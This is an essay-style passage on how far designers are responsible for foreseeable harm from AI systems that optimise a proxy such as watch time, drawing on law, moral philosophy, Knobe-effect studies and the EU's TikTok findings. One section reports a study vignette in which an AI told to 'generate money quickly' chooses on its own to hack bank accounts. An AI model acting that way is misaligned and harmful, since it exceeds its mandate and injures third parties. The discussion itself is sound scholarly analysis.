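# Designer intent and responsibility for predictable harm from AI systems that optimise a proxy

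## Proxy objectives and the kinds of responsibility

Many AI systems are trained to increase a quantity that stands in for something their makers want but can't easily measure, such as healthy patients or contented users. Sometimes this harms people regularly enough that the makers could have foreseen it, even though nobody intended the harm. Lawyers, philosophers and regulators disagree about how far the lack of harmful intent excuses the makers, and about whether such harm is an accident or part of the design.

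Suppose a company wants its video feed to be good for the people who use it. It can't measure whether the videos do them good, but it can measure how long they watch, so its engineers train the feed to pick the videos that will keep each user watching longest. Most users like the feed they get, but some of them are still watching at two in the morning most nights and go to school or work on four hours' sleep, which nobody at the company wanted.

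Watch time is this feed's *proxy objective*, the measurable quantity its designers built it to raise in place of the *true goal*, the users' benefit, which is harder to measure. "Designer" here means the people or company that choose the proxy, train the system and decide to release it or keep it running. Proxies are also common outside computing. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth points out that people who care about health count steps, and people who care about education measure test scores. He grants that proxies help people make decisions when the true value is too complicated to measure. He also separates proxies that capture part of the true value from those that only correlate with it. Watch time seems to be the second kind, since an hour of viewing is at best evidence of a user's wellbeing and not a part of it.

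The example closely follows YouTube's history. In a 2012 post, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube explained that it used to suggest videos that attracted clicks, which rewarded misleading thumbnails, and that it now suggested videos that lengthened a viewer's whole session. The company reasoned that people watched more when they were happier with what they had found. More watching also brought in more revenue. *Agentic AI* (2026) sets out both the quality and the advertising explanations for the focus on watch time, and leaves open whether watch time tracks satisfaction or favours videos that hold people's attention but that they do not value afterwards. The advertising explanation complicates matters because watch time is a good proxy for advertising revenue, and a company that cared only about revenue would have little reason to fix it. Fortune (2019) reported that critics inside and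 outside YouTube were blaming the focus on watch time for outlandish and offensive videos, and that the company was working on a further metric, "quality watch time", but had not settled how it would work.

*Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once people or machines optimise the measure itself. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) recounts that central banks had chosen monetary measures with a stable relationship to inflation and made them targets, and that in most cases the relationship then broke down. The familiar wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Marilyn Strathern in 1997 (FORRT, *Goodhart's Law*). Thomas and Uminsky add that training a neural network means optimising a measure, so the law's condition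 is met from the start. In the feed's case, long viewing probably goes with enjoyment before anyone trains on it. Training then favours whatever lengthens viewing, for good reasons or bad. Thomas and Uminsky cite Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, who said that conspiracy videos kept viewers on YouTube by convincing them that the rest of the media was lying. The law has several forms, some of them mathematical, which affect what a designer can predict.

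### Four things "responsible" can mean

The sentence "the company is responsible for the lost sleep" is ambiguous because "responsible" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart illustrated this with a story about an incompetent sea captain who lost his ship. In the retelling by Philosophical Disquisitions (2011), "responsible" refers at different points to the cause of the sinking and to the captain's duties, character and liability. Later writers have divided up the word's meanings in various ways. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) divides them into four, a division that fits the feed well.

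*Having caused the harm* is the broadest sense of responsibility. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it is a necessary element in a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. If a user is still awake at two in the morning, the set might include autoplay, a phone on the bedside table, a liking for cooking videos and a ranking built on watch time. For some users, the other conditions would not suffice without the ranking, so the feed is a cause even if it is not the main one.

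To *deserve blame*, a designer must also have had a real choice, been able to foresee the consequences, and fallen short of the care that people owe one another. Porter and colleagues argue that an AI system cannot deserve blame because it cannot choose to act otherwise, so only people and institutions can deserve it.

*Owing compensation* is a legal matter. In the common law of negligence, a claimant must show that the designer owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was of a kind the duty covered.

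*Having a duty to change the system* is a forward-looking kind of responsibility. *The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI*, quoted in *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a study of military AI, frames it as the question of whose duty it was, or is, to do something.

Small changes to the story show that these kinds of responsibility can occur separately. Suppose the engineers tested for late-night viewing before launch and found nothing unusual, but users began losing sleep a year later, when a new kind of video became popular. The company caused the lost sleep and deserves little blame for it, but has a duty to act once it has seen the figures. Suppose a new head of engineering arrives that same week. She did not cause the problem, but fixing the feed is now her job. Or suppose a designer launched the feed fully expecting users to lose sleep, and by luck none did. The designer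 deserves blame for the decision but owes nobody compensation, because liability, on Porter and colleagues' account, requires a harm that actually happened.

Someone who did nothing wrong can also have to pay compensation. Under vicarious liability, for example, an employer commonly pays for harm caused by an employee's carelessness. Porter and colleagues list causation as a necessary condition of liability, while *What's my role?* (2024) notes that a party can be vicariously responsible without any causal contribution. These claims probably conflict less than they seem to, because somebody must have caused the harm, but somebody else may have to pay for it.

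European regulators are now trying to enforce the duty to change a system against TikTok. In February 2026 the European Commission objected to the app's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and recommender (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It said that TikTok had disregarded the time minors spend on the app at night when it assessed its own risks, and it suggested screen-time breaks that would also cover the night. Further findings in November concerned users whom the feed draws into ever more videos on sadness or body image. In the Commission's view, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to a user's express request to see less of something. One remedy the Commission proposes is to disable viewing time as a signal, which would remove the proxy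 altogether.

The legal basis is the EU's Digital Services Act. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that Article 34 requires a diligent assessment of risks and Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. Neither duty depends on whether TikTok intended users to lose sleep, and breaching them can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The findings are preliminary. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false", Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, and it has also rejected the November findings, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*.

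### The ladder of mental states

Blame, and much of criminal law, depends on the designer's state of mind. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American legislatures, provides a standard scale of four mental states, which Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* ranks from most to least culpable. The table adds a fifth, lowest level for harm without any fault.

| Mental state | What it requires | The feed's designer |
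|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Bringing about the harm is the person's conscious object | She wants people awake at two because advertising sells well at that hour, and she picks watch time to keep them up. |
| Knowledge | Awareness that the harm is practically certain | She would rather everyone slept, but her trial data leave no real doubt that many users will stay up. |
| Recklessness | Conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk | A colleague warns her about teenagers and bedtime; she thinks he may well be right and launches without checking. |
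| Negligence | Failure to notice a risk of that kind that one should have noticed | It never occurs to her to look at the hours people keep, although any careful designer would have looked. |
| No fault | Nothing about the state of mind | She looked, tested and took sensible precautions, and the feed keeps people up anyway. |

*Intent* here refers to the top rung, which is having the harm as one's aim or as one's chosen means to an aim. The designer in the first row doesn't want the harm for its own sake, but she still intends it because keeping people awake is how she plans to make money. *Foresight* means believing that the harm will or may follow, without aiming at it, and covers both knowledge and recklessness. *Foreseeable harm* is harm that a reasonable designer would have expected, whether or not this one did, so the term also covers cases of negligence.

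The Code sets a fairly high threshold for negligence, a "gross deviation" from reasonable care. A civil court asks only whether the designer took the care a reasonable person would take. The lowest standard is *strict liability*, a duty to pay for harm one caused, even without proof of intent or carelessness. Several proposals would extend it to AI developers.

Where a criminal statute names no mental state, the Code's default rule requires the defendant to have acted with purpose, knowledge or recklessness. Under this rule, a designer cannot defend herself by saying she meant no harm, though she may have a defence if she was honestly unaware of the risk.

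A large user base makes it harder to distinguish risking harm from knowing that it will occur. Suppose the feed has a one in ten thousand chance of seriously disrupting any given user's sleep. The designer takes a small risk with each user, but with a hundred million users she can expect about ten thousand cases and be practically certain that there will be a great many. The same decision therefore looks like risk-taking towards each user but like knowledge of harm across the whole user base.

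### Three accounts of what matters

An *intent-based account* makes culpability depend on what the designer aimed at. The best argument for it, given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility*, is that people can choose their intentions rationally but often can't control outcomes. Two designers who build the same feed with the same aims have made the same choice, so blaming one of them more because her users happen to sleep badly would be blaming her for bad luck.

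On a *foresight-based account*, culpability depends on what the designer knew or should have known. The argument for it also starts from control but extends responsibility further. Someone who foresees a harm can still choose not to cause it, so preventing it was her responsibility whether or not she wanted the harm. The "should have known" part needs separate support, and Hart supplied some. On his view, as Greenberg describes it in *What does it say about me*, responsibility for negligence rests on a person's capacity to do what the law required. A designer who could have looked at the night-time figures but didn't had that capacity.

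An *outcome-based account* makes responsibility depend on the harm caused, whatever the state of mind of those who caused it. It begins with the person who was hurt. A teenager who fails an exam after a month of broken nights is no better off because the company meant well, and she bears the loss if the company does not.

### Why proxy harm fits these categories badly

In the standard cases, a person chooses the act, wants the harm and understands how one leads to the other, as a poisoner does. When a system optimises a proxy, its designers choose the target deliberately, and companies sometimes announce it, as YouTube did, but nobody chooses the harm. No engineer writes down how the target leads to harm either, because machine learning systems are what Porter and colleagues call "under-specified", meaning they reach a goal without an explicit set of instructions for reaching it.

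In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) explains how training can lead to harm. Quick emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgments and easier to predict, so a system trained on behaviour comes to favour whatever triggers them. This creates a loop in which what users watch becomes training data, which changes the ranking and therefore what they watch next. Someone who lies awake worrying and watches videos about worry will get more of them. Lerman calls the resulting gap between behaviour and benefit "functional, not intended". She also acknowledges that researchers still debate how far social media cause mental illness, so a designer's claim that she could not have been sure is sometimes true.

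The learned link can even defeat an effort to do good. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment on a temporary campaign to improve digital wellbeing. The campaign changed what users saw, and their responses gave the recommender new evidence. After the campaign, the recommender appears to have settled on a policy that produced more engagement than before. The paper's term for this is "algorithmic nudge reversal". The experiment measured engagement, so it doesn't show whether users ended up worse off. Still, the result was roughly the opposite of what the designers intended.

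This makes the feed's designer hard to place on the ladder. She aimed to increase viewing time, not to make users lose sleep. But an extra hour of video watched in bed at two in the morning is also an hour of lost sleep, and it is not obvious that a person can aim at one without the other (philosophers discuss such cases under the name of double effect). She may have no idea which videos will keep which people up, and still have good reason to expect that training will find some that do. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), whose authors included researchers at Google and OpenAI, gave a general warning that clicks and watch time are easy to measure and often work against wellbeing. In a large company, the designer's role may also be split among several people. One picks the metric, another sees the night-time figures and a third answers the complaints,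 and perhaps none of them knows enough to be reckless.

The word "designed" has the same difficulty. Lerman writes that these systems "perform as designed", and in her sense the lost sleep results from a design that works. The *Model Penal Code* treats "designed" as another word for "purposely", and in that sense nobody designed the lost sleep. Here, *designed harm* means harm attributed to the design itself and not to accident or misuse. The dispute is over whether foreseeable proxy harm counts as designed harm.

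## Intended and foreseen harm in the case of the indifferent chairman

The feed's designer wants more viewing and expects some users to lose sleep. Whether she harms them *intentionally* depends partly on how people use that word. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, the philosopher Joshua Knobe (2003) tested how people use it with a story about a businessman in a similar position. A vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman answers, "I don't care at all about harming the environment." He wants as much profit as he can get, so the company starts the programme, and the environment suffers as predicted.

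Knobe gave the story to 78 people in a Manhattan park. Each participant read one of two versions, picked at random. In one, the programme harms the environment, and in the other it helps the environment. In both, the chairman knows what will happen and doesn't care about it. Of those who read about the harm, 82% said he had harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of those who read about the help said he had helped it intentionally.

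To check that the result did not depend on the story being about a company or pollution, Knobe repeated the test on 42 people with a lieutenant who orders a squad up a hill and cares only about capturing it. When the order moved the soldiers into enemy fire, 77% said he had put them there intentionally. When it moved them out of enemy fire, 70% said he had not done so intentionally. Participants in both experiments also rated how much blame or praise the leader deserved, from 0 to 6. Leaders who caused harm averaged 4.8 for blame, and those who helped averaged 1.4 for praise.

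These answers contradicted a conclusion Knobe had published with the psychologist Bertram Malle in 1997, that people call an effect intentional only if the person was trying to bring it about. He cautioned that ordinary usage might be mistaken and cannot settle what intentional action is.

Later studies have mostly found the same asymmetry. *The Knobe Effect* lists early replications with other stories, cultures and age groups. The largest test of the chairman story, *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026), surveyed 2,295 people from a random sample of the German population. In the harm version, 90.5% called the effect intentional, compared with 7.5% in the help version. Managers were about 5 percentage points more likely than other respondents to call the harm intentional, and 6 points less likely to call the help intentional. That comparison was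 exploratory, one of many the study ran without correcting for their number, so it needs checking on new data.

At least one attempt to replicate the Knobe effect did not find it. In *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, Rasouli Manesh gave each of 416 Iranian university students one of sixteen scenarios, eight harmful and eight helpful. With only 26 students per scenario, the study could have missed a small difference, but probably not one as large as the one found in Germany. The choice of scenarios, the language or the population may therefore matter more than the German figures suggest.

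The German data also bear on how much intent matters to blame. On a scale from 1 to 6, respondents who thought the harm intentional gave the chairman an average of 5.3 for blame. The tenth or so who thought it unintentional still gave him 3.7. They blamed him less, but they did not let him off. (It's also possible that the influence runs the other way, and that people who feel less inclined to blame him are slower to call the harm intentional.)

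### Why people call the harm intentional

Knobe suspects that moral judgement affects how people apply the concept of intention. He thinks people are readier to say that the chairman brought about the side effect intentionally because they see that it is bad. If Knobe is right, an intent-based account of responsibility has a circularity problem. A juror might try to decide whether a company did wrong by asking whether it meant to harm its users, but her answer may already depend on her view that it did wrong.

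*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) summarises Kevin Uttich and Tania Lombrozo's hypothesis that judgements of intent depend on whether a person conforms to a norm, moral or otherwise, or violates it. This partly explains the asymmetry, because a chairman who violates a norm seems to reveal something about himself, while one who happens to comply reveals very little. *Is the Knobe Effect due to Error Management?* varied the severity of the outcome in the lieutenant story and found that it did not affect how intentional people judged the outcome to be. This counts against any theory on which stronger moral disapproval produces stronger judgements of intent.

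In a rival explanation, Fred Adams and Annie Steadman argued that "he didn't do it intentionally" usually works as an excuse, so people who want to blame the chairman avoid saying it, whatever they think about his state of mind. Knobe pointed out in his reply that Adams and Steadman accept his findings about how people use the word, and question only what can be inferred from that use. The German questionnaire gives a little evidence against them, because respondents answered the question about blame first and so had already condemned the chairman when they reached the one about intent. Some may still have felt that answering "no" would take back part of the condemnation.

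Machery (2008), in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, offers an explanation that does not depend on moral judgement. On his view, people see the harm as a cost the chairman accepts in exchange for profit, and they regard knowingly accepted costs as intentional. A free benefit is not a cost. In one of his examples, a man wants the largest smoothie in the shop, hears that the price has gone up by a dollar, and says he doesn't care. Most people say he paid the extra dollar intentionally, but they are less willing to say that he intentionally got a souvenir cup that comes with the drink. Their answers differ even though nobody in the example has done anything wrong.

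Machery's idea fits the feed's designer quite well, since she has trial data and trades users' sleep for a better number. But while the man in the smoothie shop pays his own dollar, the harm the chairman causes falls on other people, and he says he doesn't mind it, so it is not obvious in what sense he experiences it as a cost. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues doubt that a single explanation will cover everyone, because the effect varies so much between groups.

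### Robots and AI developers in the chairman's place

Several researchers have replaced the chairman with a robot, but apparently nobody has yet replaced him with an AI developer while keeping the rest of the story the same. *You Did That on Purpose!* compared a person, an android and a less human-like humanoid robot. The asymmetry appeared for the person and the android but not for the humanoid, so people seem to judge a machine this way only if it is human-like enough.

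*The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) reports seven experiments. When the stories described the agent's state of mind, participants held both robots and humans more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones. The researchers then removed those descriptions and clarified the question about responsibility, and participants instead ascribed more intention and praise for good consequences than intention and blame for bad ones. The researchers suggest that people fall back on charitable explanations when a story contains no sign of a guilty mind.

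Knobe's chairman announces his indifference, which companies seldom do. If two companies knew the same things about their users' sleep but only one had a callous email in its files, that one would probably look much more like the chairman. *The Group Knobe Effect* found that, as with individuals, whether a side effect was good or bad affected people's willingness to ascribe intentions to groups, and that people blamed groups for bad side effects more readily than they praised them for good ones.

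The closest evidence about developers comes from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026). British and American participants read stories in which an AI system hacks hundreds of bank accounts, and rated everyone involved from 0 to 100. When a user had told the system to get money by breaking into a particular bank, participants rated his blame at about 87. When he had asked it only to "generate money quickly" and the system chose hacking by itself, his rating fell to about 50 and the system's rose from 47 to 74. A designer who chooses a proxy also sets a goal and leaves a machine to find the means, so she might hope for similar leniency, but she also built the machine, which the user did not.

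A further experiment added the developer to the scenario. In one version, the developer knew from security tests that the system could attack banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the developer never ran the tests. Participants judged the two developers similarly, with no significant difference in blame or in how far they had caused the losses. This suggests that a developer gains little in public opinion by not testing.

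However, the two developers were paired with different users, which complicates the comparison. The developer that ignored its test results appeared alongside a malicious user who ordered the hacking, while the developer that skipped testing appeared alongside a user with a harmless request. The malicious user may have made the first developer look better than it otherwise would. Intent also still mattered, because participants blamed the malicious user more than the developer that ignored its results. Carro and Lagnado note that only the user directly intended the harm.

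In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), people's blame of developers also varied with how much control they thought developers had over a system's decision. *How Humans Judge Machines* reports that delegating work to AI tends to concentrate responsibility further up the chain of command. If a company says its algorithm learned the harmful behaviour unaided, people may therefore be more sympathetic to its engineers than to its executives.

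### Sidgwick, Bentham and Anscombe

Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), proposed that for exact moral and legal discussion "intention" should cover every consequence a person foresees as certain or probable. He thought that nobody can escape responsibility for a foreseen harm by pleading that he didn't desire it. His example was a revolutionary who blows up a train to kill the emperor on board. The revolutionary may regret the deaths of the other passengers, but Sidgwick found it absurd to say that he didn't intend them. By this definition the chairman intends the environmental harm, and a designer whose trial data predict lost sleep intends the lost sleep.

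Jeremy Bentham had suggested something similar in 1789, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, but he distinguished two cases. A consequence is *directly* intentional if the prospect of producing it helped move the person to act. It is *obliquely* intentional if the person saw that it was likely and acted anyway, without being moved by it. Bentham's example was the death of King William II, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot while they were hunting. If Tyrrel aimed at a stag, did not want to hit the king, and saw that he was as likely to hit one as the other, then he killed the king intentionally, but only obliquely. The feed's designer likewise harms her users' sleep obliquely.

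Bentham's two terms would settle the question of vocabulary, but Sidgwick was also making a moral claim, that a person is equally responsible for what he aims at and what he merely foresees. Elizabeth Anscombe attacked this claim in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958). She argued that if responsibility extends exactly as far as foresight, someone who does something disgraceful can excuse himself from its results by showing that he hadn't foreseen them. She held that people are responsible for the bad consequences of their bad actions, but not for the bad consequences of their good ones. Her position is therefore less helpful to companies than her insistence on intention might suggest. If releasing an untested system to millions of people is a bad action, the system's designers would be responsible for the bad results even if they hadn't foreseen them.

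Anscombe had also described a man much like Knobe's chairman. In *Intention* (1957), a worker pumps water into a house, knowing that someone has poisoned the supply. He doesn't care, because he only wants to do his usual job and earn his pay. Anscombe concluded that he pumps the water intentionally but does not intentionally poison the household. Most of the New Yorkers in the park would presumably have disagreed. But Anscombe did not think that lacking the intention made such people innocent. In a 1982 lecture, she said that an arsonist who burns down a house without caring who is inside is as much a murderer as if he had aimed to kill them.

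### Double effect and the two bombers

Defenders of the *doctrine of double effect* think that causing a harm as a side effect can be permissible where causing the same harm on purpose would not be. The idea goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who used it to explain how a person can rightly kill an attacker in self-defence. In its usual modern form, an act with a good and a bad effect is permissible if it meets four conditions:

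1. The act itself is good, or at least morally neutral.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one, and takes reasonable steps to limit the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means by which the good one comes about.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

The standard illustration of the doctrine of double effect compares two bombers. A tactical bomber destroys a munitions factory, knowing that the blast will kill civilians living nearby. A terror bomber kills the same number of civilians to frighten the enemy into surrendering. Defenders of the doctrine say that the tactical bomber may act permissibly if the factory matters enough, but that the terror bomber does wrong even if his raid shortens the war by as much.

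Companies that say "we never meant to hurt anyone" are appealing to something like the second and third conditions. That appeal would not clear the chairman. Even though he wasn't aiming at the harm, he acts wrongly under double effect because he took no steps to limit it and never considered whether the profit justified it. Running a feed that deprives teenagers of sleep for the sake of advertising revenue could be wrong for the same reasons.

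*SHAPE* (2023), a framework for judging whether influence on people is ethical, discusses the doctrine of double effect and reports that most machine ethicists and policymakers hold a system's human designers or deployers morally responsible for what it does. On that view, the doctrine applies to the intentions of the people who chose the objective and approved the release, even if the software chooses its own means.

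In lectures published as *Morality and Consequences* (1981), Jonathan Bennett raised a difficulty about where means end and side effects begin. The terror bomber needs the enemy government only to believe that its civilians are dead until the war is over. If they all got up unharmed once peace came, his plan would still have worked, and he could be delighted. Strictly speaking, then, he doesn't intend their deaths. But it is hard to see what the doctrine of double effect is for if it can't be used to condemn him.

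The natural reply is that blowing people up is too *close* to killing them for anyone to intend one without the other. Philosophers call the difficulty of saying how close is too close the closeness problem, and they have not agreed on a solution. The same problem arises for the feed. The company needs someone to be looking at the screen at two in the morning, but it has no use for his tiredness the next day. Spending an hour awake in bed seems almost inseparable from losing an hour of sleep, but the depression that may follow months of such nights is less closely connected to being awake.

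Warren Quinn tried to rescue the doctrine of double effect by changing its test. In *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences* (1989), he asked whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something in order to further his purpose precisely through their involvement. If that involvement harms them, the agent's conduct is what Quinn called harmful *direct* agency, which needs a stronger justification than other harmful conduct, even if the agent doesn't intend the harm itself. The terror bomber uses the civilians, since his plan works through what his bombs do to them, whereas the tactical bomber's raid would go just as well if they lived somewhere else.

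Quinn's version counts much more heavily against the feed's designer. A company that sells advertising has a use for the person who can't stop watching, and the viewing that serves its purpose also causes his lost sleep. It makes no difference that the company would prefer him well rested. The company can reply that he opened the app himself. Quinn thought that people should not have to serve other people's purposes without their consent, and most users agree to be shown videos. It is much less clear that somebody who has tried to stop and failed is still consenting at two in the morning.

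T.M. Scanlon disputes the doctrine in *Moral Dimensions* (2008), arguing that whether an act is permissible normally depends on the reasons for and against it, not on which of those reasons moved the agent. Judith Jarvis Thomson had made the same point with the example of a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a factory next to a children's hospital. She thought it would be very strange to tell him that the answer depends on what he would intend as he dropped the bombs, rather than on the facts about the factory, the hospital and the war.

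For Scanlon, intent affects an act's *meaning*, the significance that the agent's reasons have for other people and their relations with the agent. A present given out of affection differs in meaning from the same present given to embarrass the recipient. On this view, the chairman's remark shows everyone affected what he thinks of them and gives them reason to distrust him in future, but it does not make the programme more harmful or less permissible. A regulator deciding whether a feed may stay as it is could then ignore what the engineers hoped for, while users deciding whether to trust the company would have good reason to care.

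### Bratman's marks of intention

Applying any view that gives intent some weight requires a way to tell what a person intends, preferably without relying on what she says about it. Michael Bratman offered one in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), which treats intentions as parts of plans. A person who intends a result works out how to achieve it, rules out options that would get in its way, and keeps track of whether it is happening, adjusting what she does if it isn't.

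Bratman applied this test to two bombers. The terror bomber's target is a school full of children, and the tactical bomber's is a munitions factory next to one. Suppose each considers a troop movement that would incidentally cause the enemy to evacuate the children. The terror bomber must reject it, because his plan depends on the children being there. The tactical bomber has no such reason to reject it, and he wouldn't look for the children if he found the school empty.

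Bratman also separated *intending* a result from bringing it about *intentionally*. Knobe cites him as allowing that people bring about some side effects intentionally. The philosopher Alfred Mele at first denied that they ever do, but withdrew the claim after reading Knobe's work. With this distinction, Knobe's participants can be right that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and the chairman can still be right that he did not intend to harm it. He made no plans to harm it and would not have tried to cause the harm if it had failed to occur.

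### A 10% rise in watch time

Suppose users watch a feed for 100 million hours a day, and a new ranking model raises this to 110 million. Four million of the extra hours come from people finding more videos they like. The other six million come from compulsive use, meaning viewing that people have tried and failed to cut down. The designer's target was a rise in watch time, and compulsive use accounts for 6 points of the 10% rise she got.

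A common test of whether something was a means is whether the plan would have failed without it. Here the answer depends on the company's threshold for launching new models. If a model needs to add 3%, the four million enjoyable hours are enough, and the plan succeeds without any compulsive use. If it needs to add 5%, the plan fails without compulsive use. The designer could have the same attitude to her users in both cases, so it would be odd if her intentions depended on the threshold.

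The test also goes wrong in simpler cases. A terror bomber whose enemy would have surrendered after half as many deaths still meant to kill everyone he killed. A tactical bomber's raid could have been silent only if no bomb had exploded, but nobody thinks he intended the noise. The test is still useful for showing how far a plan depended on the harm, and a company that can meet its targets only through compulsive viewing has a strong motive not to reduce it.

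The compulsive hours are part of the quantity the designer set out to increase, and make up 60% of the increase she reports to her managers. The lost sleep is not part of that quantity, since watch time would still have risen by 10% if people could watch all night and wake up refreshed. On a strict reading, then, the lost sleep is a side effect of the compulsive hours, which is Bennett's problem again. This distinction doesn't help the designer on Quinn's test, because users are harmed through the viewing she wanted from them.

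Whether she intends the compulsive hours *as compulsive* depends on what she knows and does. Suppose she knows the split, and an engineer proposes a bedtime reminder that would halve compulsive use and leave everything else alone, shrinking the rise in watch time from 10% to 7%. If she rejects the reminder to keep those three points, she is protecting the compulsive hours, much as the terror bomber rejects the troop movement. If she rejects it because trials showed that it woke people who had already fallen asleep, she isn't protecting them. American discrimination law draws a similar line between acting "because of" an effect and "in spite of" it.

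People often use means they would rather replace, so being willing to replace a means doesn't show that someone isn't using it. The chairman might object that she was protecting viewing in general and would happily have swapped the three million compulsive hours for three million enjoyable ones. She probably would have, but the terror bomber would also happily swap his raid for a leaflet that frightened the enemy just as much, and he is still using the raid to frighten them.

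Machine learning makes Bratman's marks of intention harder to apply, because training does some of the tracking and adjusting that a planner would normally do herself. If compulsive viewing dips, the next round of training may find new videos that restore it, and nobody at the company needs to notice the dip or want it corrected. Whether the system itself then has a purpose is a separate question. Because the correction is automatic, the absence of any plan to keep people hooked is weaker evidence of the designer's innocence than it would be if she chose the videos by hand.

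Now suppose that she never knew the split. Her dashboard showed a 10% rise, which pleased her. She intended more viewing, but she could not have intended compulsive viewing as such, because it played no part in her thinking. She didn't intend it on Sidgwick's wide definition either, since she didn't foresee it. That seems right if nobody could have told the two sorts of hours apart at the time, and in that case she deserves little or no blame.

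It seems less right if the figures were a day's work away and she didn't ask for them. It seems quite wrong if she suspected what they would show and told the analysts not to look. She would then be knowingly running a risk, which is recklessness, even though she could truthfully say that she had never seen the number. If we judged her only by what she aimed at, or only by what she actually knew, she would benefit from keeping her dashboard simple. Judging her by what she should have known avoids this. It also shifts the argument from her state of mind to the checks that a careful designer would have made, and people in the industry may honestly disagree about those.

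Keeping the feed running is one of the designer's decisions, so once an analyst has shown her the split of six million and four million, she can no longer plead ignorance. If she then leaves the ranking as it is, the question of the bedtime reminder comes up again, and this time her reason for refusing it matters.

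## Whether a system's regular side effects belong to its purpose

An outsider may never learn why the designer kept the ranking, particularly if she didn't write down her reasons, but he can measure what the feed does. Some people think a system's regular effects are enough to establish its purpose. On that view, a feed that keeps people awake month after month is *for* keeping people awake, whatever its makers intended.

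People who count a system's regular side effects as part of its purpose often quote Stafford Beer's slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does", which its admirers shorten to POSIWID. Beer was a British management consultant who promoted cybernetics, the study of how large and unpredictable systems regulate themselves.

### What Beer meant

Beer illustrated the slogan with examples from his own life in his 1979 book *The Heart of Enterprise*. A car company supplied its repair shops by moving spare parts between them, so slowly that his car developed new faults before the garage had fixed the old ones. Beer guessed that the company wanted to limit the money tied up in stock, but to him as a customer, the arrangement was a system for not supplying spare parts. His home in Wales was forty miles from a mainline station, so he also concluded that the purpose of the railway network was to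 discourage him from travelling by rail.

Beer knew these examples were a little absurd, and took them to show that observers assign a system its purpose. Jose (2022), in *A System Is Designed to Do Exactly What It Does, Or...*, adds that observers also choose where a system begins and ends. An advertiser may see the feed as a system for finding customers, while the father of a tired teenager may see it as a system for keeping his son awake. Beer's approach gives no reason to call either wrong.

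Beer aimed the slogan at people who design, run or promote a system and want others to judge it by their intentions. He saw no point in saying that a system's purpose is to do something it always fails to do. In a 2001 lecture, published as *What is cybernetics?* (2002), he called the slogan "bald fact" and a better starting point than moral judgement or the usual claims of good intention. He was therefore not offering it as a way to accuse anyone.

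When Beer did want to blame people, he used a different idea. *The Culpabliss Error* (1996), a talk for his seventieth birthday, opens with the managers of a London department store who ranked every part of the shop by a proxy, profit per square foot, and found that the coin-operated toilets came first. He then describes decisions with "perfectly predictable consequences" that the people responsible don't acknowledge. One was to seal diabetes pills in foil packs for hygiene, although diabetes often makes people's fingers clumsy, and Beer, who took the pills himself, often had to pick them up off the floor.

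Beer's charge over the pill packs was "culpable ignorance of consequence", which he shortened to "culpabliss", and he wanted newspapers to run a weekly column headed "They should have known". He didn't claim that dropping pills on the floor was the packs' purpose. His account bases responsibility on foresight and doesn't need any claim about purpose.

### Alexander's hospital and buses

In 2025, Scott Alexander criticised the slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does" on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, by applying it to cases where it gives silly results. It implies that a cancer hospital's purpose is to cure about two thirds of its patients, when the hospital is trying to cure as many as it can and cancer is hard to cure. It implies that the Ukrainian army's purpose is to be stuck in a stalemate for years, when the stalemate exists because the Russian army is also trying to win. It also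 implies that the purpose of New York's buses is to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide, which Alexander calls an unintended side effect of carrying New Yorkers around.

He also searched X to see how people used the phrase. Those who gave an example nearly always picked the worst thing a system does and called it the system's one true purpose.

The hospital falls short of its goal, whereas the buses achieve theirs and also produce exhaust. The feed could be like either. If its purpose is to benefit users, then it is like the hospital, partly failing at something difficult. If its purpose is to increase watch time, it is working very well, and the lost sleep is a side effect, like the exhaust from the buses.

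Alexander offered a way to choose between such descriptions in his reply to critics, Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*. One reader had insisted that the hospital, given its money and staff, really was designed to cure 66% of its patients. Alexander asked which description would better predict what the hospital does next. If the cure rate were heading for 70%, nobody would try to get a doctor drinking again to lower it. If a cheap and easy new policy would cure more people, the hospital would eventually adopt it.

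On this test, depriving users of sleep is not the feed's purpose, because nobody at the company would support a 4 a.m. alarm that woke users but didn't get them to watch anything. The company's stated purpose, "benefiting users", predicts that it would adopt the bedtime reminder. If it rejects the reminder to protect its viewing figures, "increasing watch time" predicts its behaviour better.

### Side effects that somebody has weighed

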